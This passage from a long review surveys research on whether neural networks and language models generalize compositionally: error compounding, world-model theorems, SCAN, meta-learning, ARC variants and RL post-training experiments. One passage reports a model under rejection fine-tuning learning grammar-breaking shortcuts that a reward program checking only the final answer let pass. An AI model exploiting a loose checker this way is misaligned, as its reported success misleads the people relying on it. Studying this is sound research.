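The guarantee also applies only to text like the training text. Models learn combinations of common skills first and may never learn some combinations of rare ones. An engineer with an unprecedented problem may need a combination that hardly ever appears in ordinary writing. Answering questions about a passage is also easier than completing a project in which each step depends on the one before.

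### How errors accumulate over many steps

A system that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ, if errors are independent and a single error ruins the result. For 30 steps, this is about 0.74 when p = 0.99 and 0.21 when p = 0.95. The chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99 and at 14 steps when p = 0.95. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, the system can make at most about one error per 1,440 steps on average.

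Checking each step can greatly improve these figures. Suppose p is 0.95, and a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and never rejects correct work. Of 1,000 attempts at a step, 950 are correct, and the check rejects 45 of the 50 errors and accepts the other 5. If the system redoes each rejected step until it passes, about 99.5 per cent of accepted steps are correct, and the chance of completing 30 steps correctly rises from 0.21 to about 0.85.

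This works only if the check detects the error, the system can still undo the step, and a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. Some steps can't be undone, as when a cook puts too much salt in a sauce. A system that misunderstands the problem may also repeat its mistake at every attempt, and then approve it when checking its own work.

Errors can also be far from independent even when a system doesn't check its work. Suppose a system understands 95 per cent of tasks and gets every step of those right, but misunderstands the rest and gets every step wrong. Its average success rate per step is 95 per cent, and so is its success rate on 30-step tasks. But later steps may be harder because the system has to keep track of more results, in which case a success rate measured on short tasks makes long ones look easier than they are. Experiments in which errors do compound are therefore more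 informative than the formula alone.

An agent can succeed even if its individual steps are unreliable, provided every mistake can be undone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for environments with finitely many states, where every state can be reached from every other. In each state, the agent takes an action that has some chance of bringing it a step closer to the target. If it continues this way from wherever it lands when a step fails, it will eventually reach the target with probability 1.

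This agent has one fixed response to each state and acts without comparing options. Yet it returns to its target after every setback, as Soares expects of systems that finish long projects. But whoever chose the responses had to know which actions lead closer to the target.

### What the training data must cover

A system that performs every familiar step correctly can still fail on a new combination, because its training may not determine the right answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyse this problem in kernel models in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* Kernel models are simple statistical models that predict the output for a new case from its similarity to the training cases, and they approximate how some neural networks learn. In this theory, each input has several parts, such as a colour and a shape, and the similarity of two inputs depends only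 on how many parts they share. A red circle is therefore more similar to a blue circle than to a blue square.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model can respond to a new input only by adding up values for the parts, and for any groups of parts that occurred together in training. When an input has two parts, a and b, the model's output for a pair it trained on is

f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

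The last term is specific to that pair and allows the model to fit any training data. A new pair has no such term, so the output is f₁(a) + f₂(b). The model can succeed on new pairs only if the right answer is a sum of this kind.

Some kinds of reasoning fit this form. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the model can give each item a score and conclude that A ranks above C. But suppose it must judge whether two items belong to the same group, where A and B are in one group and D and E in another. If all four pairs below are new, its output should be higher for (A, B) than for (A, E), which requires f₂(B) to be greater than f₂(E). It should also be higher for (D, E) than for (D, B), which requires the opposite. The model therefore can't infer from A = B and B = C that A = C, however well it learned the training pairs.

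Even when a sum would give the right answer, the model may not learn the right values. In one task, symbols stand for numbers from −4 to 4 and the model must add two of them. If the training pairs all include the symbol for zero, a model that gives some weight to whole pairs will partly memorize them, and its answers to new sums will be too small. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's worked example, the answers shrink to two thirds of their correct size, so 3 + 3 comes out as 4. According to their formula, pairing three symbols instead of one with all the others in training would raise that answer to about 5.1.

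A model may also learn a shortcut. In another task, the context determines which of two features the model should use. When the training data left out too many combinations, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and many models relied on it. Image-recognition networks made the same kinds of errors on versions of both tasks built from pictures, and did worse than chance on the version with the strongest shortcut. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and they note that other ways of learning might not have the limits of kernel models. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) offer a theory in which learners break concepts down into simpler ones that they can reuse in similar contexts. The theory allows concepts to interact in more complex ways than addition.

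Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, ask how much a learner could infer only from noticing which parts of its inputs are interchangeable. In their basic task, the input is three symbols. A hidden rule turns the first two into an intermediate result, and a second rule combines that result with the third symbol to give the answer. If inputs beginning "2, 7" and inputs beginning "5, 1" have always had the same answer when their third symbols matched, a learner that knows the answer for 2, 7, 9 can guess that 5, 1, 9 has the same answer. The data's coverage is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from its training data by a chain of such substitutions. A learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for answering inputs outside that coverage.

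Chang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, on tasks with random rules, so that only substitution would help. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test input whose separate steps had appeared in training. In practice, though, the models treated two beginnings as interchangeable only after the two had led to the same result several times in training. They became reliable only at around 20,000 examples, about a third of all the combinations available. On inputs outside the coverage, they did no better than chance, however long they trained.

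A learner that needs to see k agreements before it makes a substitution needs roughly n^c examples to handle every combination of familiar steps, where n is the number of symbols and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. For k = 2, c is 2.25, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the required data by almost five. The number of possible inputs, n³, grows eightfold, so the learner has to see a smaller share of them. The exponent measured in experiments was 2.26. It stayed about the same when the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, which suggests that a larger model doesn't make up for missing combinations in tasks like these.

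Showing the models the intermediate results during training helped a lot. In a task with three rules, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Writing out each result turns a long combination into single steps that the model can learn separately. This helped less when one symbol affected the answer both directly and through the intermediate result, because two beginnings with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share that symbol. On this task, models that didn't write out the steps needed extremely long training to reach 96 per cent accuracy, even with nearly every combination in the training data.

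Coverage limits learners that rely on substitution, and Chang and colleagues describe two ways to go beyond it. A learner may discover a general property of a rule, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter. Or it may use one operation at several points in a task, so that practice at one point improves performance at the others. Real tasks have many such regularities, but the random rules were designed to exclude them.

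In those experiments the rules always came in the same order. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the operations. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on some sequences of operations and tested them on others. When the operations were random letter substitutions, models trained only on final answers got none of the new sequences right, while models trained to write out each step were nearly perfect on sequences of the length used in training.

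The models trained only on final answers had much higher accuracy, 70 per cent, with more ordinary operations such as sorting letters or picking out vowels, but many of the new sequences had the same overall effect as a sequence from training. When Pruthi and colleagues removed this overlap, accuracy fell to 4 per cent. Both these models and those trained to write out the steps got worse as the test placed operations in positions where they had rarely appeared in training.

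These results are compatible with Arora and Goyal's theory, which assumes that avoidable loss keeps falling. The work on coverage is about what data a model needs for that to happen. The training data must include each skill in combination with a variety of others, rather than just once, but a model that writes down its intermediate results needs less variety.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

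Richens and colleagues' main result concerns how much an agent must know to reach many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state never changes. As in the result about retrying, the agent can get from any state to any other.

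A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, such as getting to the kitchen and turning on the dishwasher at the next step. It may also allow a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, given the goal and what has happened so far. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate on a nearly hopeless goal, as long as no other agent could do much better.

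Theorem 1 states that, for n greater than 1, the policy alone is enough to estimate every P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. The bound is the same even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, if it keeps to that rate on goals up to depth 451. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to P. With P = 0.01 and the original n and δ, it could be 0.02, twice the probability itself.

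The method offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability P, and the agent will press it 25 times. To achieve its goal, the agent must either turn left first and then light the lamp at most k times, or turn right first and then light it more than k times, so its first move commits it to one of the two bets. This goal has a depth of 51, because the first move counts as one sub-goal and each of the 25 tries adds two more, pressing the button and getting a result.

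Turning right is almost certain to succeed when k is 0, and turning left is certain to succeed when k is 25, so an agent that chooses well will switch from right to left at some k in between, close to the typical number of times the lamp lights. With P = 0.5, an agent that always chooses the turn more likely to succeed will first turn left at k = 12 or k = 13. Dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate for P of 0.48 or 0.52.

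Allowing the agent a failure rate of 0.1 gives it no more freedom here. At k = 11, turning right succeeds about 66 per cent of the time and turning left about 34 per cent, so turning left would give a failure rate of nearly a half. The estimate in this example is therefore much better than the theorem guarantees. It requires only the agent's first move for each value of k, so nobody has to watch the agent press the button.

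By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the size of any P if it cares only about the next state. To light the lamp with a single press, the agent needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. If all the buttons are equally likely to work, any choice is perfect, whatever that probability is.

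Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of their method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method's estimates were still good. For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.034 after agents had trained on 10,000 steps of experience, compared with 0.157 after 500 steps. However, these agents had been built to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent's choices, but not whether agents built in other ways would acquire one.

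The original proof doesn't cover agents that choose at random or can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both, for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance, and we could learn nothing from its choices. With P = 0.5, 25 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the extension raises the upper bound on the error from about 0.11 to about 0.19. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random, such as a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, with the lengths of the runs varied.

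Oddly, the result for agents with limited sight holds even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will come across the button often enough, and needs knowledge only for its first move. The goals also refer to the real state of the environment, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counted for less.

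### Whether a recombiner of skills could meet the condition

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model. They also say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could have a table with the right first move for each of the bets about the lamp, and fixed rules for walking to the button and pressing it. Anyone who read the table could work out P, but the agent would only look up its moves and would never compare two outcomes. Trial and error could have filled in the table correctly without any forecasting.

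The agent in the theorem gets its goals from outside, as does the planner that Ngo imagined. The agent might also have goals of its own, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

A system that recombines skills could meet the theorem's condition if its skills contained the right information. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can repair a machine or find an engineer. The robot may have learned repair and navigation separately, along with a heuristic of going to the engineer when a part is badly burnt. If the heuristic works well, it reflects how often such repairs fail. Heuristics of this kind, covering enough different choices, would together contain a world model.

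New bets are harder for such a robot. If it has never had to choose between at most 12 successes and more than 12, it has to work out the answer from its experience. It could recall how often the action works, multiply by 25 and compare the result with 12. Each step is a familiar skill, but by combining them the robot predicts what will happen and chooses its move accordingly, which is a small piece of consequentialist reasoning. A recombiner can therefore meet the condition either by having learned the answers in advance or by working them out when needed, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

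An agent that recombines skills usefully might also fail to meet the condition. A cook can make a wide range of dinners well without knowing whether a faulty burner will light more than 12 times in 25 tries. The proof needs only a small set of goals for each probability, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also work, but they have not shown that ordinary cooking or engineering tasks would.

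Small mistakes in carrying out the steps raise the bound on the error only slightly. If an agent loses 1 per cent of its chance of success at each of 51 sub-goals, it keeps about 60 per cent of the best possible chance, which is a failure rate of 0.4. For P = 0.5, the bound then rises from 0.11 to 0.13. But if the agent loses 5 per cent at each sub-goal, it keeps only 7 per cent of the best possible chance, and the bound rises to 0.37. P could then be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87.

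## Tests of systematic generalization in neural networks

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the human mind because they gave no reason to expect systematic generalization. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and a theory of the mind ought to explain why.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) sets out why, if the mind works with symbols, it is easy to explain how someone who understands "John sees Mary" also understands "Mary sees John." A symbolic system represents each sentence as a relation, seeing, with one slot for the person who sees and another for the person seen. A system that can fill the slots with John and Mary can also swap them. A neural network represents each sentence as a pattern of activity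 across many units. This pattern need not have separate parts for John, Mary and seeing, so the network could handle one sentence and fail on the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematic behavior; they didn't claim that networks could never show it. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the two had "no principled objection" to the view that a network might implement a symbolic system. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the need for an explanation by imagining a language with only four sentences. A list of the four would be enough to use the language perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three.

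An engineer may not need that explanation to judge how far recombination can take an AI system. It matters more whether networks succeed on new combinations, and with what training.

### A new verb

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested systematic generalization with SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the usual kind for machine translation, and held back different sets of commands for testing.

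| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", trained only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", trained only by itself | 1.2% |

The random test required some recombination. The training set might not include "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", but it included each half many times in other commands. A network could recombine these parts, and one reached about 93 per cent accuracy after training on only 4 per cent of the commands.

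The command "jump" gave a purer test of recombination. Training included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The networks could then carry out "walk twice" but not "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" when that was the command trained only on its own, because left turns also occur in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data still showed how that action fits among others.

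Accuracy rose gradually with more examples. After training on eight combinations with "jump", a network got 38 per cent of the others right, and after 32 it got 88 per cent. This resembles the later finding by Chang and colleagues that networks need to be trained on a part in a variety of combinations. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would have needed no combinations with "jump". Even the successes were inconsistent, as one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

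Other researchers soon varied the test. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), one follow-up rearranged familiar words, such as "around" and "right", and again found that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks did better but made unsystematic errors. Two later tests were closer to ordinary language. In COGS, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas, and in CFQ, they translate questions into database queries.

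### Practice at recombining

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a standard transformer could pass most of these tests if it was first trained on recombination. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning how to learn.

1. A program invents a small language by choosing random meanings for a few words. Some name colours, and others are instructions for arranging coloured circles.
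2. The network receives examples of phrases in this language with their meanings, together with a new phrase. The examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "dax fep" three red ones. The new phrase might be "lug fep".
3. The network gives its answer, and training adjusts the weights towards the correct one, three blue circles.
4. The program invents another language, in which "fep" may be the name of a colour.

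Because the meanings keep changing, it helps to work them out from the examples and combine them, but not to memorize what "fep" means. Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 such episodes, then froze its weights and tested it on a language they had kept out of the training, which it had to learn entirely from the examples in its input.

They gave the same language to 25 people. Besides "fep", it had "blicket", which puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki", which swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. If "wif" is green, "dax" is red and "lug" is blue, then "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. The people studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new phrases with the examples still on the screen.

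People interpreted the new phrases correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks answered every item correctly when Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer, and 82.4 per cent correctly when they sampled its answers according to their probabilities. When the correct answer was longer than any in the examples, people answered correctly 72.5 per cent of the time and the network did so 77.8 per cent of the time. Networks of the same design that trained only on the 14 examples, without the earlier practice, got none of the new phrases right.

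The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. This was partly because Lake and Baroni had trained it to, by replacing the correct answer in a fifth of the training questions with one produced by simulating these mistakes. The shared mistakes are therefore much weaker evidence about how networks learn than its success on new phrases.

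For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created the changing languages by shuffling which word went with which action, so that "jump" might mean walking in one episode and looking in the next. The error rate on new combinations with "jump" was 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for a transformer trained in the ordinary way. On the parts of COGS that test new uses of words, the rate fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. But the network failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new language resembles the ones practised, even if the phrase to be interpreted is unlike the examples.

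### How narrow the success was

Woydt and colleagues compared the languages used to train the network with those used to validate it. If one ignores which word stands for which rule or colour, 179 of the 200 validation languages had a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network still had to infer each word's meaning from the examples, but it may have memorized how those rules interact. If so, the task required less recombination than one would infer from the scores.

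They also looked for the languages on which the network did worst. In one, it answered only 41 per cent of the questions correctly and often confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", so the network had to separate their effects. The other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so checking a guess against them could have revealed the mistake. Woydt and colleagues blame the training, in which the network must answer straight away and cannot test and correct its guesses. They see more promise in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

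Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They kept the language from the experiment with people but generated 100 new phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. One phrase differed from a phrase in the original test only in repeating a colour fewer times. The network's accuracy on it was 62 per cent when green was the colour that appeared only by itself in the examples, and 16 per cent when yellow was.

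The network was also limited by the rules it had practised, which all produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word for repeating something five times, but not for repeating it nine times or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, though it had practised with three and five.

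Lake emailed them to suggest shuffling the examples, in case the network had trouble only with one particular order. Shuffling raised correct answers to the phrase above from 46 to 64 per cent. So the original figure exaggerated the problem, but the order of the examples shouldn't affect a system that had worked out the rules. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides separate support for the general approach. In that study, a network trained by meta-learning succeeded on new combinations of colours and animals and, like people, learned better when similar examples were grouped in blocks.

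Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test their new phrases on people, who had got about a fifth of the original ones wrong. People might also find some of the new phrases hard, but it would be surprising if they did worse because a circle was yellow. The criticism is strong against the claim that these networks generalize as people do, but weaker against the narrower claim that practicing recombination makes networks better at it, since the ordinary networks failed almost completely. How useful such practice is for a general AI system depends on how wide a range of combinations its training can cover.

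### From words to shapes

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests systematic generalization with pictures instead of words. Its format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

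In Compositional-ARC, three signs determine what happens to an object. In one episode, objects of a certain shape might rotate, objects of a certain colour might move one cell to the right, and objects next to a certain other object might grow to the left. Twelve examples show each sign alone and each pair of signs. The model then has to transform an object that has all three.

A transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained by meta-learning on about 83,000 such episodes, got 78 per cent of the test grids exactly right, although its training had not included the test's combinations of three changes. Three general language models of the time did far worse. GPT-4o scored 1 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.7 per cent and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, 0.5 per cent. When the examples instead showed the full combination of three changes, o3-mini scored 64 per cent, so it could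 often copy a combination it had seen but could hardly ever build one from separate changes.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the language models, because only the small network had practised this kind of puzzle. The score of a language model specialized in ARC puzzles rose from 0.7 to 78 per cent after further training on the examples from the test episodes, none of which showed all three changes together. The small network also relied on examples with pairs of signs to work out triples. It averaged 87 per cent over four versions of the test, but only 21 per cent when Mondorf and colleagues removed those examples and left it with single signs.

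Models have improved a great deal since then, at least on the original ARC puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026), a survey, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent on those puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 54.2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It attributes the drop to the greater depth of composition in ARC-AGI-2. It also notes that every system scoring above 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 used a form of search, generating several hypotheses for each puzzle. These scores are less informative about recombination than scores on Compositional-ARC, because nobody knows which parts of the puzzles, or which combinations of parts, were in these models' training data.

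Tests usually present ARC grids to language models as digits, each standing for a colour. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that replacing the digits with other symbols, while keeping the puzzles otherwise the same, lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a strong model, from 77 to 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 22.5 to about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This is a milder form of the problem with yellow circles, and it suggests that the model's grasp of the parts was tied to the symbols usually used to represent them.

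*PotARCin* (2026) scores models on five aspects of each task. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus each passed any single aspect on 67 to 91 per cent of tasks, but passed all five on only 38 to 58 per cent. On another set, P-ARC, they passed all five on 4 to 8 per cent. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger ones have appeared since, so these figures are not an upper limit for models in late 2026. They do show that testing only one aspect of a puzzle can miss failures on others.

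### Finding the parts that a goal requires

In SCAN, the command determines the actions and their order. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a test in which the model has to find the actions itself. The model receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must turn the first into the second, using moves such as shifting a row, swapping two neighbouring columns or rotating a block of four cells. Any sequence of moves that produces the second board counts as correct.

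A later move can also undo most of an earlier one, so five moves may leave only two digits away from where they started. It is then hard to tell from the target which moves lead to it. In SCAN, by contrast, the command "jump twice" never changes the actions that "walk" produces.

Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million boards solvable in one to nine moves. The largest, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6 per cent of new boards generated in the same way as the training boards, though some needed up to 12 moves. It solved 55.3 per cent of boards designed so that the moves would interfere. Length was only part of the difficulty, since the model solved just 54 per cent of the specially designed boards made with five to eight moves, which was within its training range.

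When Qi and colleagues changed these boards so that the moves mostly acted on separate areas, the largest network's success rate rose to 78.4 per cent. When they instead supplied every move except the last, as tests like SCAN effectively do, it rose to 65.3 per cent, or 78.4 per cent if the network could make eight attempts. Some of this second improvement was to be expected, because a network with only one move left to choose has fewer chances to make a mistake. The first change kept the number of moves the same, so it gives clearer evidence that familiar skills become harder to combine when their effects interact.

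The networks output their moves without trying any of them on the board. They may have predicted the effects internally, but their scores show that a network can often find a suitable combination of skills for a desired result without any search outside the network.

Even this test gives the model the available moves and a view of the whole board, and each move always has the same effect. These simplifications let researchers know which skills a network has practised, which is rarely possible with a large language model. They also remove much of what makes an unfamiliar situation difficult. A cook whose oven has failed, for example, has to notice that the pan, the lid and the neighbour are relevant, and may have to try the burner to find out whether it works. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which models play small interactive games, keeps more of this difficulty, and the best score in the March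 2026 survey was 12.58 per cent.

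## Training experiments on whether language models learn to combine skills

A large language model brings to a new task a vast number of skills learned from its training text, and nobody has a list of them. Early evidence on whether such models could combine their skills was discouraging. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues represented the steps of fixed algorithms as graphs. According to He and colleagues' summary, the paper showed that transformers can perform worse as the composition becomes more complex. Since then, RL post-training has become the main way to improve models' reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to combine skills in new ways or only makes them more likely to do what they already could.

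The second group relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes experiments by Yue and colleagues in which RL-trained models did much better than the same models before RL with one attempt each, but often lost that lead with many. For example, if RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2 per cent to 60 per cent per attempt, the original model still has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so RL adds almost nothing by this measure.

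The way RL works makes this plausible. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same problem, each scored 1 or 0, and adjusts the likelihood of each according to

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets a value of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, because no attempt did better than any other. This kind of RL can therefore reinforce only what the model already does sometimes.

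### Training on pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can teach a model to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16" so that a model couldn't guess what they did. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another reverses a string, so applying the first and then the second turns "tihess" into "sehit".

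Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They first taught it the functions one at a time by rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. The questions included each function's code when the model generated its answers, but the researchers removed the code before training, so the model had to memorize what each function's name meant.

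In the next stage, the model saw only the functions' names. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets, trained the model on problems that used one set and tested it on problems that used the other. The reward depended only on the final answer.

| Training in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
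| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent but barely improved accuracy on combinations. RL on pairs also improved accuracy on chains longer than any in the training, raising it from about 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four functions. Accuracy fell from 64 to 27 to 15 per cent as the chains got longer, a steeper fall than independent errors would produce, perhaps because several of the functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

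Yuan and colleagues also compared the models by pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the RL-trained model's lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On harder problems, it grew. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 on 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found little benefit from RL because they tested it on problems the original models could already solve.

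RL on pairs changed the kinds of mistakes the model made on three-function problems. Before it, the model ignored part of the problem in more than half of its answers, often treating the problem as if it contained a single function, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than a third. After RL, it never ignored the composition, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying an individual function wrongly.

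RL may have restored an ability that the first stage of training had suppressed, rather than taught a new one. That stage used about 116,000 solutions with one function each, which may have trained the model to stop after one. Before that, Llama had probably been trained on plenty of computer code with nested functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise the related objection that new composition is hard to distinguish from the strengthening of existing patterns in a model with so much earlier training.

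However, the benefit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic skills for both tasks solved about 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 per cent, although neither version had any RL on Countdown. A model with the same RL on strings but no training in Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

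This transfer fits Yudkowsky's expectation that abilities come in bundles, but the two tasks may share only a modest skill, such as working through a problem in order and using each result in the next step.

### Shortcuts in a task where every step can be checked

To avoid the uncertainty about earlier training, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar. Each of 20 letters can expand into certain longer strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. For example, if "b" expands into "dff", the model may replace "dff" with "b". The model first trained on random sequences of single expansions and contractions.

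The model was then trained with RL to reduce a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. The reward program checked the format and the final letter, but not whether each replacement obeyed the grammar. On the harder problems, contracting one piece at a time took too many tokens, so the model could succeed only by finding a shorter method.

The model found two kinds of legitimate shortcut, neither of which had appeared in the initial training. One collapses a sequence of contractions into a single step. For example, if "ae" contracts to c and "bc" contracts to a, then "bae" can become a directly. The other makes two unrelated contractions at once, such as turning "dffae" into "bc". Single contractions dominated early in RL, but the shortcuts that collapse a sequence began to rise at around 5,000 training iterations and were more common by about 12,500. By the end, most of them repeated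 shortcuts the model had found earlier.

Before RL, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, it could solve problems in both groups within 16 attempts, although its RL training had included no problems that hard.

Here RL turned combinations of familiar steps into new single steps, which the model could use as parts of later solutions. This is a small case of a system adding to its own skills, which Gillen and Barnett's examples of large scientific projects seemed to require. However, it took thousands of rounds of training, whereas a scientist may have to invent a method during a single project.

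Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules of the grammar. A successful attempt can contain a bad step that happened to be harmless, and training only on successes teaches the model to copy that step too. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an illegal replacement occurs in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Because the replacement occurs in 75 per cent of failures but only 50 per cent of successes, GRPO makes it less likely, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy it from the two successes. This may also be why Yuan and colleagues got so much less from rejection fine-tuning on pairs.

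The initial training mattered too, because RL led to shortcuts only when that training had often shown several contractions in a row. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another model on data with about as many contractions but fewer runs of them. Both models got the same problems during RL, but the second hardly developed shortcuts, so practice with the individual steps was not enough.

They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. The task was to simplify logical circuits, with made-up symbols for the operations. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to remove one operation at a time, after which it rarely solved problems that needed a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. Each of these solutions used at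 least one valid shortcut.

The variable names kept changing, so the model had not simply memorized strings. It also learned to simplify "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits, although its training had neither demonstrated nor required this. The part in brackets is always false, and the shortcuts that the training did require also removed a part whose value never changed.

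### When practice with the parts was not enough

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Select and Improve*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on arithmetic modulo 11 (counting returns to 0 after 10), with arbitrary symbols replacing the digits. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number.

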